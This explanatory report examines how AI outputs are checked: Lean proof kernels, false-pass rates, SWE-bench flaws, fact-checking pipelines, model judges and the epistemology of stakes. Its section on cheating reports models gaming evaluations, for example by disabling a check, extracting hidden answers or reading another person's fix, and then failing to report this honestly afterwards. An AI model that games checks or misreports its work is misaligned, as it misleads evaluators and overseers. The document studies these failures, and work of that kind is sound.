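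The consistency proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. It assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, which nearly all mathematicians accept. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, even though the point was to avoid relying on that kernel. This apparent circularity is not a serious problem in practice, because con-leche would be unsound only if its proof contained an error that happened to trigger an unknown bug in the official kernel. That is much less likely than either fault alone, unless the model that wrote the proof was looking for such a bug.

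Con-leche could still fail if the compiler that turns it into a working program has a bug. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's.

Since October 2026, Lean has included a command that runs a proof through the official kernel and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Checking all of Mathlib with con-leche takes about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. De Moura warns that the current method will not work for the largest projects, some of which may exceed a billion lines.

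Con-leche's most prominent use came a few weeks later, when Alpöge published the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis and mathematicians hurried to check it with that kernel. A reader who runs con-leche and confirms that the final theorem matches the statement in Mathlib has to trust very little else.

### When the written proof differs

AI companies often publish a formal proof alongside a conventional paper. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It showed that a smooth flow under a suitable outside force can develop infinite values in a finite time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote the results out fully in Lean. Lean checks only the formal proof, though readers might assume it had also checked the paper.

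Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that it had not. Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof based on this factorisation:

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither of its factors is negative for the values in question. ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, was supposed to write the faulty argument in Lean. It instead found the correct factorisation and produced a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

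When a model translates a proof into Lean, it writes some code, Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, and the model revises the code until it does. No step checks whether the code still follows the original proof. If that proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues report four examples, two of them from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof:

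| Claim | Written proof | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| The cubic is never negative for x ≥ −1 | Wrong factorisation | Correct factorisation |
| For a symmetric matrix A, the diagonal entries of A² never add up to less than zero | Correct, and changes the coordinates first | Correct, but keeps the original coordinates |
| A bound on the solution of an equation used in the Navier–Stokes proof | Uses four more derivatives of the input than of the solution | Uses five more |
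| A bound on a pressure term in the Navier–Stokes proof | Depends on the size of the difference between two flows | Also depends on how steeply that difference varies |

The third example is the easiest to follow in detail. OpenAI's paper considers an equation whose input is a function F and whose solution is written N⁻¹F. It bounds the solution and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5:

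paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest value that F or any of its first m derivatives reaches, and C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The paper's bound, which Lean did not check, is stronger because it requires less information about F.

That does not make the paper's bound wrong. The paper's argument reduces to summing terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies k, and that sum is finite. The Lean code sums terms that shrink faster, which requires the extra derivative. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct.

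Their objection is therefore a reason to doubt the text but not the theorem. In Paper 194, by contrast, the Lean code does not check the main theorem. Which kind of doubt matters depends on the reader. An engineer who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the Lean proof. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another problem has to check the paper's argument, because the Lean code proves only the five-derivative version.

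Bastounis and colleagues go too far when they write that a correct formal proof gives no information about whether the written one is correct. The formal proof at least shows that the written proof's conclusion is true, and many bad proofs are discovered because their conclusions are false. If the formal proof includes the same intermediate results, it confirms those too.

They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do. This result applies to methods that must work on every possible text, so it doesn't prevent people from comparing one paper with one set of code. GPT-6 Astra Ultra pointed out each of the two Navier–Stokes discrepancies in under four minutes, although confirming them by hand was slow and delicate.

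Other researchers are trying to make the formal proof follow the written one. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) divides a written proof into parts and translates each separately, and demonstrates this on proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. *AIProver* (2026) instructs its agent to give every intermediate result in the source paper a matching result in Lean, to use it where the paper does, and to keep the paper's method. *LeanSide* (2026) lists other measures of faithfulness. In one test, researchers insert an invalid step to see whether the system silently repairs it, which would have detected what ChatGPT did with the cubic.

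### What people still have to do

Someone still has to read the definitions. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 recommend that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the building of formal libraries. Once experts have checked a definition in a shared library, nobody has to check it again for each new theorem. This would help most with cases like the sporadic groups, where the meaning of the whole result depends on one project's unread definitions.

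People also disagree about what a Lean check lets them know. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls believing them "basically an appeal to authority". Following Descartes, he holds that he does not know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

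Friedman recognises that this standard is much stricter than the ones people use elsewhere. Most people would say that they know what a calculator tells them, and mathematicians routinely rely on published theorems whose proofs they have never read. If knowledge requires only well-supported true belief, a reader who has seen good answers to Buzzard's four questions knows that the theorem is true. Friedman's case is stronger for understanding than for knowledge. Mathematicians learn from a proof by testing it against their own mental pictures, and a kernel's acceptance gives them nothing to test. A reader could therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding why.

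Lean cannot check whether a proof credits the people whose ideas it uses, either. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction depends on. Friedman also objects that OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its 722 papers, which leaves no named person to answer questions about them.

Checking all this takes time, and the Yang–Mills committee faced complaints for holding the proof back while it checked. In early November it planned to publish the Lean version first and the 1,147-page written proof later (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). The first release, on 10 November, was missing part of the proof (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). On 25 November the committee released everything else it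 had received from OpenAI, including further Lean proofs. It marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew about.

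## Outputs verified by tests, sources and reviewers

Lean can check only what somebody has written in its language, but most AI output is ordinary code, research reports and advice. People call such output verified when it passes tests, cites sources, or another model or a person approves it. All of these checks accept some wrong outputs, so anyone relying on a pass has to work out how much evidence it gives that the output is correct.

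### What a pass is worth

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and half of them are correct. A checker passes 95 per cent of the correct outputs and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. That makes 475 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones, so 83 per cent of the outputs that pass are correct. If 900 of the 1,000 had been correct to begin with, the checker would have passed 855 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, and the figure would be 98 per cent. In general:

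share of passed outputs that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of all outputs that are correct, s is the share of correct outputs that the checker passes, and f is the share of wrong outputs that it passes (its false-pass rate). In the table, s is always 0.95.

| False-pass rate | 90% of outputs correct | 50% correct | 10% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.8% | 98% | 84% |
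| 20% | 98% | 83% | 35% |
| 60% | 93% | 61% | 15% |

A pass from the same checker is therefore much weaker evidence on harder work, where more of the outputs are wrong. The false-pass rate, f, usually matters more than s. If half the outputs are correct and f is 20 per cent, only 83 per cent of passed outputs would be correct even if the checker passed every correct output. Halving f instead would raise the figure to 90 per cent. If s and f are equal, the formula reduces to p, so a pass gives no evidence that an output is correct.

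Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try, and keeps trying until the checker passes something. If the checker passes 95 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, the answer that passes will be correct less than 5 per cent of the time. Lean avoids this problem because it almost never passes an incorrect proof.

The formula also treats f as fixed, which is optimistic. Mistakes on harder tasks may be subtler, and a model trained to pass a particular checker may learn to make mistakes that the checker accepts.

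### What people verified in SWE-bench Verified

Programmers check code by running tests, and the best-known benchmark that does this is SWE-bench, released in 2023. It uses real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before a person fixed it, and must write a patch, or change to the code. One set of tests checks that the patch solves the problem, and another checks that it breaks nothing else. The model doesn't see either set.

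Many of the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, were unfair. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a patch could pass only if it produced a warning in exact words that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks for unclear descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them found a serious fault. This eliminated 68.3 per cent of the tasks, and OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on the new one.

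"Verified" in the name describes the tasks, not the patches models write for them. The developers were mainly checking s, the share of correct patches that would pass. If they noticed that a wrong patch could pass, they could report it only in a free-text field for other problems, so the review did not estimate f.

The tasks still had faults. The research group Epoch AI once estimated that 5 to 10 per cent were flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of those audited. Some tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One set required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so a correct patch that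 used another name failed. Other tests covered problems that the description left out.

OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model found difficult, and the 59.4 per cent applies only to those. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. That is still well above Epoch AI's estimate, and the other 362 may include more such tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page.

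OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix or the text of the task in some cases, which suggests that they had seen some of the tasks and fixes in training. This weakens the claim that the models can fix bugs they have never seen, but not the claim that a particular patch is correct, because a remembered fix still works. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same and use a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

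OpenAI later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Human reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark was tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, so a pass on those tasks may be very little evidence that the model solved the problem.

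### What maintainers think of code that passes

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects and were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements.

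To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34 per cent acceptance therefore scored 50.

Some rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Whether a working but badly written patch counts as a false pass depends on the specification. Someone who needs the bug fixed tonight might accept it, but someone who has to maintain the code for ten years might not. The standard used also affects a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers'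 decisions. Both figures are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are short.

An earlier and much smaller study by METR (2025) had a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38 per cent of tasks, but none of the patches that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a patch after the maintainer commented on it. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the problems. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer may be smaller now, but a newer test score alone cannot show that.

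### Models that cheat on tests

A model can also pass a test by finding a way around it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at NIST, searched its own records for such cases. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking any stated rule if its result no longer measures what the evaluator intended.

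In some cases, the model looked up the answer instead of working it out. OpenAI's o3 downloaded a newer version of the software it was supposed to fix and read how somebody else had fixed it. In other cases, the model passed the automated scoring without doing the task as intended. CAISI describes a task in which a built-in check was wrongly stopping a program. OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to correct the data that triggered the check, but it disabled the check instead, and its patch passed. In a hacking exercise, GPT-4o was meant to use a specific software flaw to make a server stop responding, but it flooded the server with random data, which had the same effect.

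Successful cheating was rare on most of these benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman report it in about 0.3 per cent of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8 per cent on an internal hacking benchmark called CVE-Bench. CAISI had AI reviewers search the transcripts, because there were too many for people to read, and people then confirmed each successful case. The figures are lower bounds because they exclude any cases the AI reviewers missed.

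The problem was much larger when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

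A test suite's false-pass rate therefore depends on the model being tested. The rate is higher for a model that looks for loopholes, so an f measured with last year's models may be too low for this year's.

### How fact-checking pipelines work

No test suite can check a biography or a research report. Researchers instead use automated pipelines, which *LLMpedia* (2026) describes in three steps:

1. A model splits the text into short claims that each make sense alone.
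2. The software retrieves evidence, usually from a web search.
3. A model judges whether the evidence supports each claim.

The final score is usually the share of claims that have support. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that it depends partly on how the first model splits the text. For example, only the daily limit is wrong in the sentence "Extra Strength Tylenol is a painkiller that contains acetaminophen, comes in 500 mg pills and has an American limit of 4,000 mg a day." If the model splits this into four claims, three are right and the score is 75 per cent. If it keeps the description of the product together, there are two claims and the score is 50 per cent.

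The model may also change a claim while splitting the text, in which case the checker passes a claim that the text doesn't contain. This seems uncommon. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 claims with the original text and found a factual discrepancy in only one. Another 13 claims needed the surrounding text to make sense.

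Retrieval can also cause subtler errors. *LLMpedia* searches only for the name of the article's subject, so the article's wording cannot influence which evidence it finds. Most pipelines search for each claim separately. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the example of checking whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. A search may return pages that mention the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and a model can easily confuse the two years. The paper's own system was least accurate on claims like this, which seemed familiar but not certain. It judged 67.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with 80.4 per cent of the claims it was least sure about, perhaps because rare names in those claims make searches more precise.

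The largest problem is in the third step. Zheng and colleagues measured each checker's false-pass rate f, the share of unsupported claims it accepted. The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 human-labelled claims.

| Checker | Searches the web? | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 42% |
| SAFE, using GPT-4.1 | Yes | 66% |
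| VeriScore, using GPT-4.1 | Yes | 50% |
| FIRE, using GPT-4.1 | Yes | 48% |
| FActScore, using GPT-4.1 | Yes | 47% |
| VeriFastScore | Yes | 36% |
| EAVer, using Qwen3-8B | Yes | 36% |

Search helped GPT-4.1 less than one might expect, and it did slightly worse with SAFE than alone. Training helped more. EAVer uses the small Qwen3-8B model, which accepted nearly every claim until Zheng and colleagues trained it on examples of careful checking. After training, it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

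Suppose that 70 per cent of the claims in a report have support and the checker passes 95 per cent of those. If it also passes 36 per cent of the unsupported claims, 86 per cent of the claims that pass have support. If it passes 66 per cent of the unsupported claims, the figure drops to 77 per cent, so a pass raises the reader's confidence by only seven points.

These rates cover only the claims that a checker extracted in roughly the same words as the annotators did. For FActScore and FIRE, only a minority of claims matched this way, so their rates are less certain. The rate also depends on the kind of error. BeQu's judge rejected nearly all statements that contained a detail from the wrong entity, but such swaps are probably easier to detect than the mistakes models make on their own.

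### Why a supported claim may still be false

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Suppose a model writes that the American limit for Extra Strength Tylenol is 4,000 mg a day and cites a page from 2010. The page supports the claim, but the limit changed in 2011, so the claim is now false. If the model instead writes "3,000 mg" and cites a page about the Canadian bottle, the claim is true but the page doesn't support it.

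*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, has its judge decide separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the available evidence as a whole does. The judge may not use other sources to excuse a bad citation, and a source that supports only part of a claim counts as partial support. The second judgment comes closer to establishing whether the claim is true, but it still depends on which evidence the researchers collected.

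Many evaluations address only the first question. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on searching the web and writing reports with citations. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a relevant page. But the proportion of cases in which the page supported the specific facts ranged from only 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who opens a few links to check that they work and look relevant would miss most of these failures.

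More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

Onweller and colleagues call this measure "factual accuracy", which is misleading. A claim fails if the cited page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is unsure. Their software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to support. The results show that readers often cannot confirm a claim from its citation, not that 23 to 61 per cent of the claims were false.

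The share of citations that pass a check can depend heavily on whether partial support counts. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models gave when answering open questions in biomedicine, all of them to real papers or records. According to a model judge, 37.4 per cent fully supported the claim, 46.7 per cent partly supported it, and 15.9 per cent did not support it. A developer could therefore report that 37 per cent of the citations were good, or 84 per cent if partial support counts. Most of the citations came from one model, DeepSeek-V4, so neither figure describes AI citations in general.

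Published rates vary widely for reasons like these. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 per cent, and another on which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. The benchmarks differed in their systems, questions and rules, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

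### When one model checks another

The judge in most of these studies is itself a language model. *OpenBioRQ* used two, a GLM model and a Claude Opus model. GLM marked 15.9 per cent of citations as pointing to the wrong paper, and Opus marked 10.6 per cent.

GLM rejected more of Qwen's and DeepSeek's citations than Opus did, but fewer of GLM-5.1's (56.7 per cent, against 64.9 per cent for Opus). This is consistent with judges favouring output from their own family of models, but it is weak evidence because GLM-5.1 gave only 97 real citations and the difference comes to eight of them. Earlier studies cited by Romanchuk and Bondar found the same tendency, as well as preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. Onweller and colleagues cite work showing that reasoning models are also biased when used as judges.

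Developers often add a second judge to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of all outputs are correct, and that each judge passes 95 per cent of correct outputs and 20 per cent of wrong ones. With one judge, 83 per cent of the outputs that pass are correct. With two judges whose mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of wrong outputs pass both, and 96 per cent of the outputs that pass both are correct. But if the second judge passes 80 per cent of the wrong outputs that the first one passed, that share is only 85 per cent, barely better than with one judge.

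Language models seem to share many mistakes. Ashuach and colleagues found that models were right or wrong together on 80 per cent of factual questions. If their mistakes were independent, two equally accurate models would do so that often only if each got almost nine in ten questions right, or almost nine in ten wrong.

AI reviewers can also miss one kind of fault more than others. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the AI-assisted review flagged weak tests, which let wrong patches pass, in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, while human engineers flagged them in 9.4 per cent. This was the largest difference between the two reviews.

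Romanchuk and Bondar object to recording a model's guess as an observation, which they call semantic laundering. Their objection applies to judges too. On their account, a step adds warrant (what entitles somebody to believe a statement) only if it brings new observations or new rules of inference that somebody has validated. Passing a statement through a tool brings neither.

Romanchuk and Bondar give an example in which a "validator" model agrees with an "analyst" model's decision and the software marks the decision as "validated", although neither model has received any new evidence. They argue that a better validator would not help, because it would still only generate statements. They conclude that using one model to judge another is unsound whenever the software treats both models' statements as the same kind of thing.

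That conclusion is too strong for a judge with a good record. If a judge has passed 95 per cent of correct outputs and 10 per cent of wrong ones on similar work, then by the formula its approval raises the chance that the next output is correct from 50 to 90 per cent, even if it made no new observations. The evidence comes from the judge's record, which somebody had to measure against answers known to be right or wrong. A "validator" with no such record might pass wrong outputs as often as correct ones, in which case calling an output "validated" adds no evidence that it is correct.

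A model is an especially doubtful reviewer of its own work. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating in security exercises tried to cheat at least some of the time. When the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not reliably mention these attempts. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes described it as allowed. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but the same misunderstanding would affect both the work and the review. Asking a model whether it followed the rules is therefore a poor substitute for reading the record of what it did.

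### What human reviewers miss

Human approval usually carries more authority than a model's, but human checkers also make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified gives a rough idea of how often. In 2024, developers screened 1,699 tasks and removed about 1,160. OpenAI used 500 of the roughly 540 left, and the later audit found serious faults in 82 of those 500. If every removed task was faulty, the developers missed about 7 per cent of the faulty tasks. OpenAI thinks the screening also removed some good tasks, so the true figure is probably higher.

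At least 16 per cent of the tasks the reviewers passed were faulty, even though three people looked at each task, any one of them could reject it, and they missed only 7 per cent of the faulty ones. This happened because most of the original tasks were faulty. When the material is poor, even a careful human check can leave more errors than a careless check of good material.

Reviewers also reject good work. The maintainers in METR's study turned down 32 per cent of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, although they rated most of these patches as nearly ready. The review was somewhat artificial because the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks. Still, a single maintainer's decision is clearly noisy, and another maintainer might have decided differently.

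None of these studies planted errors in AI outputs and counted how many the reviewers missed. An organisation could do this with its own staff to measure f directly for human reviewers. It would need to mix the planted errors with ordinary work at a realistic rate, because people who expect to find an error may look harder.

### What a signature covers

A signature shows that somebody approved an output, but not what they checked. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR said it had an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions after their review. Their approval therefore does not show that OpenAI agreed with the findings.

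METR's name on the report also provides only limited assurance. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers can take the report as METR's honest view, but they cannot assume that METR would have been free to publish a less favorable one.

A pharmacist who signs off a model's answer about acetaminophen may have compared the figure with the current American label for that product, or may have read the answer quickly and noticed nothing odd. Only the comparison with the label checks the answer against a specification. A sign-off is much more useful if it records what the signer compared the output with, which parts they read, and whether they had the authority to reject the output.

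## How stakes and deployment change the standard

A model that gives the right dose limit 99 times in 100 is reliable enough for a quiz, but probably not for a hospital ward. Philosophers disagree about whether the higher stakes change what "know" means, whether anybody knows the limit, or only what people should do with the answer.

### The bank cases

Philosophers usually discuss stakes with a pair of stories about a bank, which Keith DeRose introduced in 1992. *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which Bob and his wife want to deposit money on a Friday afternoon, but the queues are long. Bob suggests coming back on Saturday. When his wife says the bank may be closed, he replies that he knows it will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago.

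In the low-stakes story, it doesn't matter much when they pay the money in. In the high-stakes story, they have just written a large cheque, which the bank will refuse if the money isn't in the account before Monday. Bob has the same evidence in both stories, and the bank will in fact be open in both. Many philosophers judge that Bob knows the bank will be open in the low-stakes story but not in the high-stakes one. They explain the difference in three ways.

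**Contextualism**, which DeRose defends, holds that "the epistemic standards that S must meet" to count as knowing something vary with the situation of the person who says whether S knows it (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology*). One speaker can therefore truly say that Bob knows something while another, with more to lose, truly says that he doesn't.

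**Pragmatic encroachment** is the view that "know" has one meaning, but whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for that person. Jason Stanley defends a version of this view, as do Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, who tie knowledge to action. On this view, if it would be foolish for Bob to go home based on his evidence, he doesn't know that the bank will be open, no matter who is talking about him.

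**Classical invariantism** denies both claims. On this view, one fixed standard determines whether Bob knows, and the stakes affect only whether he should act without checking. Classical invariantists can still explain why he seems to know less when the stakes are high. For example, worry might make him less sure, and he may then no longer have the belief that knowledge requires.

Rebuschi and Lihoreau (2009), in *Contextual Epistemic Logic*, describe the dispute in terms of the possibilities that a person has to rule out in order to know something. One such possibility is that the bank has changed its hours since Bob's last visit. For a contextualist, the speaker's situation determines whether Bob has to rule this out. On the encroachment view, Bob's own situation determines it. An invariantist says that neither does. (Rebuschi and Lihoreau count Austin as an invariantist of the moderate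 kind, who thinks the fixed standard is low enough for people to know many ordinary things.)

### What people say when the stakes rise

All three positions draw on how people ordinarily use the word "know", which experimenters can test. Rose and colleagues gave one of the two stories to each of 4,504 people in 15 countries, then asked whether Bob's statement "I know the bank will be open" was true. They left out the 22 per cent who misread how much was at stake. Of the remaining 3,530 people, 85 per cent called the statement true in the low-stakes story and 82 per cent in the high-stakes one. In a sample this large, that difference is statistically significant, but it is tiny.

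The story may have hidden a larger effect, because Bob says "I know" in both versions and people tend to accept what a character says about his own mind. In some of DeRose's versions, the high-stakes speaker says "I don't know", so the same habit could lead people to agree with both speakers.

Other experimenters ask how much evidence a person would need to know something. In one study by Ángel Pinillos, people read about a student called Peter and said how many times he would have to proofread a paper before he knew it had no typos. They gave higher numbers when more depended on the paper. In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025) used both methods with 17 populations in 11 countries. They found no effect of stakes when the story fixed the evidence, but found one when people had to say how much evidence was needed. They conclude that people's beliefs about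 when to say "knows" differ from how they actually use the word.

A newer method produces a much larger effect. *The Stakes Effect* (Shurakov, 2025) repeats and extends an experiment by Dinges and Zakkou in which people imagine they have said "I know the bank will be open tomorrow". They then imagine a phone call that brings either unimportant news, news that missing the deadline would be a disaster, or evidence that the bank may be closed, and they choose whether to stand by what they said.

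| News in the phone call | Withdrew "I know" | Withdrew "Peter knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 7% | 11% |
| The stakes are high | 53% | 61% |
| The bank may be closed | 95% | 94% |

Some people may have doubted the original claim from the start, so Shurakov ran the experiment again with only those who had first chosen to say "I know". When the stakes rose, 43 per cent of them still withdrew that statement, compared with 6 per cent after irrelevant news.

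The results in the right-hand column are a problem for pragmatic encroachment as well as invariantism. In that version, the speaker has the urgent paycheck and Peter has no more to lose than before, yet most people stopped saying that he knew. Contextualism predicts this result because the speaker's stakes have changed.

An invariantist can answer that people withdraw statements for reasons other than thinking them false. For example, someone whose partner is about to rely on a remark may not want to be responsible for it. Shurakov points out that Dinges and Zakkou have already argued against explanations of this kind. Still, asking people whether they stand by a statement is different from asking whether it was true, and when Rose and colleagues asked the second question, the stakes hardly affected the answers.

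The most useful result for evaluators is that 82 per cent of people said Bob knew even when a mistake would have had serious consequences. Someone who reads that a model "knows" the dose limit may likewise not assume it knows the limit well enough for hospital use, so evaluators who intend a strict standard have to state it.

### What each position would have an evaluator write

Suppose a model gives the correct American dose limit for Extra Strength Tylenol in 99 per cent of tests, and a quiz company and a hospital both want to use it. In the table, 99 per cent accuracy is assumed to be enough for knowledge by an ordinary standard.

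| Position | Report for the quiz company | Report for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | "The model knows the limit" | "By the standard this ward needs, the model does not know the limit" |
| Pragmatic encroachment | "A player who relies on the model can know the limit" | "A nurse who relies on the model alone does not know the limit" |
| Invariantism | "The model knows the limit" | "The model knows the limit, but nurses should check its answer before acting on it" |

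If the contextualist is right, the quiz company's sentence could go from true to false when someone copies it into a brochure for hospitals, even though the model and the test results haven't changed. Journalists and sales staff often move sentences between settings this way.

The encroachment row is about players and nurses because, on that view, only the stakes of whoever is supposed to know count. A model loses nothing if a patient takes too much acetaminophen. Taken literally, the view therefore seems to imply that the hospital's stakes affect whether the nurse knows the limit but not whether the model does. When people make claims about what an AI system knows, the speaker and the system nearly always face different stakes. The philosopher McKenna argues that cases like this favour a form of contextualism over Stanley's view.

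One could try to extend the view to the model itself. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) proposes research on whether practical or moral considerations should affect what an AI system ought to believe. Its examples include scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The defendant's interests are at risk in that case, so an extended view would have to count harm to other people among the stakes.

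The three evaluators disagree about the word "know", but they can agree that the model is right 99 per cent of the time and that the ward needs higher accuracy. A report that gives both the measured accuracy and the accuracy needed is useful whichever evaluator is right about the word.

### The pass mark for acting

The accuracy needed can be calculated from the value of a right answer and the cost of a wrong one. Let B be what a user gains by relying on a right answer, C what the user loses by relying on a wrong one, and p the probability that the answer is right. Not relying on the system counts as zero. Relying on it is worthwhile on average if

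pB − (1 − p)C > 0

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(B + C) > C, so the user should rely on the answer only if

p > C / (B + C)

In a quiz that gives one point for a right answer and takes one away for a wrong answer, B and C are both 1 and the pass mark is 50 per cent. If wrong answers lose no points, C is 0 and any guess is worth making.

For the dose limit, suppose that a right answer saves someone from having to find the bottle and read the label, and call that gain 1. If a wrong answer does 999 times as much harm on average, the pass mark is 999/1,000, or 99.9 per cent. The model that was right 99 per cent of the time fails this standard, though it easily passes the one for the quiz. The values for gain and harm are invented, and the pass mark is only as good as the estimates behind it.

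B, the value of a right answer, depends on what the user would do without the system. It is small in this example because the label is nearby. If the label has worn off and no pharmacy is open, a right answer might be worth 50 times as much, and the pass mark falls to 999/1,049, or about 95 per cent. A system can therefore be good enough for people with no alternative but not for people who have one.

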